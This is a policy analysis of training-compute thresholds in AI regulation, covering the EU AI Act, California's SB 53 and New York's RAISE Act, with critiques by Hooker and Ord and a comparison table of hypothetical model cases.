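The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks this approach is a mistake. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker headed the research group Cohere For AI when Cohere summarised her work for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. She cites the gains after training described earlier and the rapid improvement of small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

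These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because parameter count isn't the same as training compute. By the 6ND formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while training a 176-billion-parameter model on half a trillion tokens takes 5.3 × 10^23. Some of the small models that beat larger ones may therefore have used more compute. The leaderboard still shows that a fixed amount of compute produces more capability each year, which is a problem for any fixed threshold.

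Hooker also doubts that anyone can say where the threshold should be. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but they are much less reliable for forecasting when it will be able to do a particular task. Researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Neither the EU nor the US justified the number it chose. Heim and Koessler agree that the right level is highly uncertain, but they defend the threshold as a precaution against models that might be dangerous.

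She also complains that the rules left FLOP poorly defined. The European Commission's guidelines have since dealt with much of this, for example by explaining how to count synthetic data, but they don't solve the problem of a product that combines several models, each below the threshold. Developers can also evade specialised thresholds. Under Executive Order 14110, a developer could avoid the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data. One model had already exceeded that threshold sixfold without appearing much riskier than its predecessors.

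Hooker adds that FLOP can't distinguish a model with safety training from one without it. Heim and Koessler's general reply, that she overlooks the purpose of a filter, works here because later tests can distinguish the two models. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold. Suppose that ten of 500 new models could cause serious harm, and a filter selects 40 models, including nine of the ten. The regulator doesn't have to examine the other 460, and tests can clear the 31 harmless models among the 40. But even careful testing will miss the tenth dangerous model, because the filter didn't select it.

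Hooker would replace the fixed number with a ranking. Regulators would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk, then examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year. The EU's threshold for risk of poverty is also relative, set at 60% of median income. A ranking would adjust as models improved, and regulators would have a predictable amount of work.

Ranking models by test results requires results for all of them, which brings back the question of who must test. The outcome also depends on what counts as a model. If developers report 200 models, the top 5% is ten, but if they also report 2,000 slightly modified versions, it is 110. A fixed percentage would also select the same share of models each year, whether many had become dangerous or none had.

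### Ord's change of view

Ord has become less pessimistic about thresholds. In early 2025, he wrote that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". By October, he said only that it could "potentially undermine" such measures and "complicate" the strategy. Both versions include the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performing like one trained with 10^27.

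He mainly changed the conclusion he drew from it. In October he added that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because he still expected the most capable models to exceed them. He also told regulators to assess models with the inference compute that users could realistically apply, and suggested capability thresholds as another way to identify models of concern.

This is a reasonable position if the aim is to find the most capable models. It is less reassuring to a regulator worried about a fixed danger, because a model can be far behind the leading ones and still be able to help an attacker. Ord similarly argues that inference scaling widens the range of models whose stolen weights could help a thief with a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons.

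### How well does the filter work now?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP no longer selects just a handful of models. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported exceeding it. They also knew of a few others, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, that outsiders estimated to be above it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross it in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

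The unit that has to evaluate these models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With the same staff, 165 models would mean more than four per person. Many would be old by then, and some would be versions of one another, but the unit couldn't examine them all in the depth described in the previous section.

Training compute is also a poor guide to how the most capable models rank. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less of it than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025, because the company had concentrated on improving a smaller model after pre-training. GPT-5 thus seems to have broken the pattern cited in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece written when GPT-4 was current, which defended thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models had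 consistently been those trained with the most compute. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

Grok 4 may be an example of the opposite problem. By Ord's account, xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on post-training alone, ten times the EU's threshold, without much apparent improvement in performance.

A first filter still works despite mistakes like these if the models involved are far enough above the threshold. GPT-4.5 having more training compute than GPT-5 would matter if lawmakers placed the threshold between them, but a law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would very likely require tests for both. The closer the threshold is to the compute used in the largest training runs, the more likely it is to miss a leading model whose developer found a way to improve it with less training compute.

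A fixed training-compute threshold starts to miss capable models as the compute needed to train them falls. At Ansari's estimate of a threefold fall per year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at one point takes 10^24 about two years later. A threshold that once covered every model with that capability will miss new ones trained with a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek-R1 showed that a threshold can miss even a model that competes with the best of its time.

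Nobody outside the companies and regulators can calculate how often the filter fails. Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German trade press article, notes that developers haven't officially published exact FLOP figures for proprietary models such as those in the GPT-4 and Gemini families. There are also no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. The filter still works because the EU requires developers to report when they cross the threshold, but the secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to argue about where the threshold should be.

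### Should the EU change its threshold?

Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that it hadn't committed to doing so, although it could without a new Act. Separate amendments to the AI Act, which entered into force in July 2026, gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products. They didn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

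It isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Heim and Koessler read the Act's phrase "most advanced" models as a moving target, which would mean raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Regulators might also raise it after learning that models just above it are harmless. A higher threshold would spare smaller companies, which can afford more compute each year. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, a 10^25 FLOP run they priced at $7 million in mid-2024 would cost about $3.3 million by late 2026.

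Cheaper chips let more companies train a model with 10^25 FLOP but don't make that model any safer, so raising the threshold because chips are cheaper means accepting more risk in return for less paperwork. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make models trained with the same compute more capable. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of those improvements as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society may also get better at defending itself, which would make a given capability less dangerous.

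Raising the threshold may not save the Commission much work for long. If the forecast for 2028 is right, a tenfold increase to 10^26 would exclude 84 of the 165 models. It would also exclude models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the Austrian regulator RTR puts at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin. Excluding a model whose test results are no longer impressive might be sensible, but the higher threshold would also exclude stronger models trained with the same compute.

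Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying one order of magnitude below the largest training run. Officials would not have to revise it, but the scope of the law could depend on a single company. If the largest run grew from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would immediately rise from 10^25 to 10^26, and dozens of models might fall below it without becoming less capable.

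*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. It recommends that policymakers be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as update its number. European law already has some of this flexibility.

### A safety buffer

A regulator could catch more models by keeping compute as the filter but lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about one order of magnitude to allow for improvements that developers and users may find after training. If a regulator thought models became worrying at 10^25 FLOP, it would start requiring tests at 10^24.

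They didn't expect post-training gains to let a model catch up with one pre-trained on orders of magnitude more compute. They wrote this before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a tenfold buffer would cover the gain from extra inference on most language tasks, but not on tasks with sequential reasoning or easily checked answers.

The buffer also has to cover more than inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation and related methods could save another factor of ten. A buffer large enough for both would lower the threshold to 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to treat language models as general-purpose, so the threshold would exclude hardly any of those models. A regulator therefore has to accept that a higher threshold will miss some models, or find another way to detect them.

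A threshold of 10^24 FLOP seems workable if crossing it leads only to notification and a few cheap tests. If it brought in 100 more models a year, running four benchmarks on each would cost their developers $400,000 in total, at Hobbhahn and colleagues' guide price of $1,000 per benchmark. The regulator could reserve expensive hacking tests for the models that did well. The burden would be heavier if the lower threshold triggered every duty in the AI Act, because many start-ups and some universities could afford a training run of that size, which cost only about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

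The second stage also needs agreed tests. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, states that the Commission had not yet requested formal standards for general-purpose models. Companies can follow the code of practice, but only formal standards would give them a legal presumption of compliance.

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

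Ord suggests a more selective version of the buffer. The law would cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if its developer had trained it to benefit from heavy inference. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be covered if it could reason at length, but an ordinary chatbot trained with ten times as much compute would not.

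The condition makes sense because extra inference helps most when a model has learned to use it. It would have excluded many models when Ord proposed it in early 2025. As reasoning training becomes standard, it excludes fewer models, and the rule turns into a simple training-compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

Lawmakers would also have to define which training counts. Nearly any fine-tuning on worked solutions teaches a model to write out more steps. A definition based on the developer's purpose would be easy to dispute. One based on results would require a test, such as measuring how much the model's score rises when its inference budget increases tenfold. An open-weight developer could also release a model without reasoning training and leave others to add it. Pistillo and Villalobos's conversion rule would make this definition unnecessary, but a model's status would then depend on how people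 use it.

### Rules based on the developer

A law can also set its threshold by company instead of by model. California's SB 53 uses both. It applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention inference for users. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer of such a model and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

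A company has to meet both conditions, so the revenue test narrows the law. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has lighter duties than a larger company with the same model. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties under the law for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous the model is, unless the company also develops a model above the threshold.

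The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million in compute, if their developer had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so a model could cross the compute threshold without meeting the cost condition. Later amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test like California's. Illinois's SB 315 is also developer-based.

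The 2025 version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. This directly addressed the distillation loophole, but $5 million is a lot to spend on a distilled model. At the same prices, it buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1.

A law could drop the model threshold and cover all models from any company that spends heavily on AI compute. If inference counted toward that spending, the law would cover a company that kept each training run small but ran many copies of its models. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Ord thinks concerns about hidden internal progress may strengthen the case for regulating companies instead of individual models.

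Spending is probably a better test than revenue, since a well-funded laboratory may train a leading model before it sells anything. Both tests miss small companies that build a very capable model cheaply, and people who improve someone else's model. They also cover a large company's harmless models, although the law could let the company focus most of its effort on the few that pose real risks.

California's thresholds are harder to change than Europe's. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Ord notes that SB 53 also wouldn't allow regulators to switch to capability thresholds.

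### Several triggers, any of which is enough

A law could instead apply to any model that meets at least one of several conditions. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing training compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. European law is close to this, but the extra duties apply to a model below the compute threshold only after the Commission designates it.

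The triggers may overlap enough to keep the extra work manageable. Suppose 40 models exceed the compute threshold and 25 exceed a test score, with 20 in both groups. Fifteen models have enough users to qualify, but ten of them already meet another trigger. The law would cover 50 models, only ten more than a compute threshold alone would catch.

A regulator could get scores for the test-score trigger by requiring every developer above 10^23 FLOP to run one or two inexpensive benchmarks. It could also use results others have published, and order a full assessment when a model below the threshold does unexpectedly well. Independent testers often try popular open-weight models soon after release, so using published results would work better for those models than for a closed model with few customers.

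More triggers also make the law less predictable, because a developer can't know in advance how many users it will attract or how its model will score in an outside test. Notifying the regulator after an unexpected result is a modest burden compared with withdrawing a product, so the triggers that are hard to predict should lead first to further tests.

### Four test cases

The differences between these designs are easiest to see with specific models. The four below are hypothetical, though two borrow their compute figures from real ones:

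- The large but weak model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, has no reasoning training and does poorly in tests. Its developer is a large company.
- The reasoning model took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and does very well with a large inference budget. Its developer has little revenue and spends little on compute.
- The open-weight model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and is unremarkable at release. Other people later give it reasoning training and a better scaffold. Its original developer is small.
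- The internal model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and can reason at length. A large company uses it for its own research and never releases it.

| Design | Large but weak | Reasoning model | Open-weight, improved by others | Internal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter at 10^25, then tests | Flagged, then cleared | Missed | Missed | Flagged if the rule covers unreleased models |
| Filter with a buffer, at 10^24, then tests | Flagged, then cleared | Flagged, and tests decide | Flagged at release, but later gains need a retest | Flagged if the rule covers unreleased models |
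| Ord's two tiers | Not flagged | Flagged | Missed at release | Flagged if the rule covers unreleased models |
| Any one of compute above 10^25, test score or reach | Flagged by compute, then cleared | Flagged if someone tests it or it becomes popular | Flagged if it becomes popular or someone tests the improved version | Flagged by compute if the rule covers unreleased models |
| 10^26 plus revenue, as in SB 53 | Not flagged | Missed | Missed | Flagged |
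| All models from developers with high compute spending | Flagged | Missed | Missed | Flagged |
| Top 5% to 10% on Hooker's index | Probably not flagged | Flagged if it is tested and ranks high enough | Flagged only if the improved version enters the ranking | Flagged only if developers must report unreleased models |

The large but weak model causes little trouble under any design. At worst, a company runs some unnecessary tests that it can easily afford. The designs differ more in how they handle the reasoning model. A buffer and Ord's two tiers both catch it without relying on anyone to notice it. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have missed it, even if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model, because its compute would have cost only about $2.5 million.

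None of the designs deals well with the open-weight model, because the people who make it dangerous may each add very little training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here is about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning at 1% of the original compute would use 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and a scaffold would use none. A buffer at least makes the original developer test the model before release, while it can still withhold the weights. The developer would have to test the model with the kinds of improvements that others are likely to make.

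For the internal model, when the duties begin matters more than whether they depend on compute, test scores or revenue. The model is far above every compute threshold in the table, yet on Ord's reading the EU's rules would require no oversight until the company put it on the EU market. SB 53 applies once a company begins training a frontier model, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU could cover this case without changing its 10^25 threshold by applying some of the duties when a company starts using a model internally.
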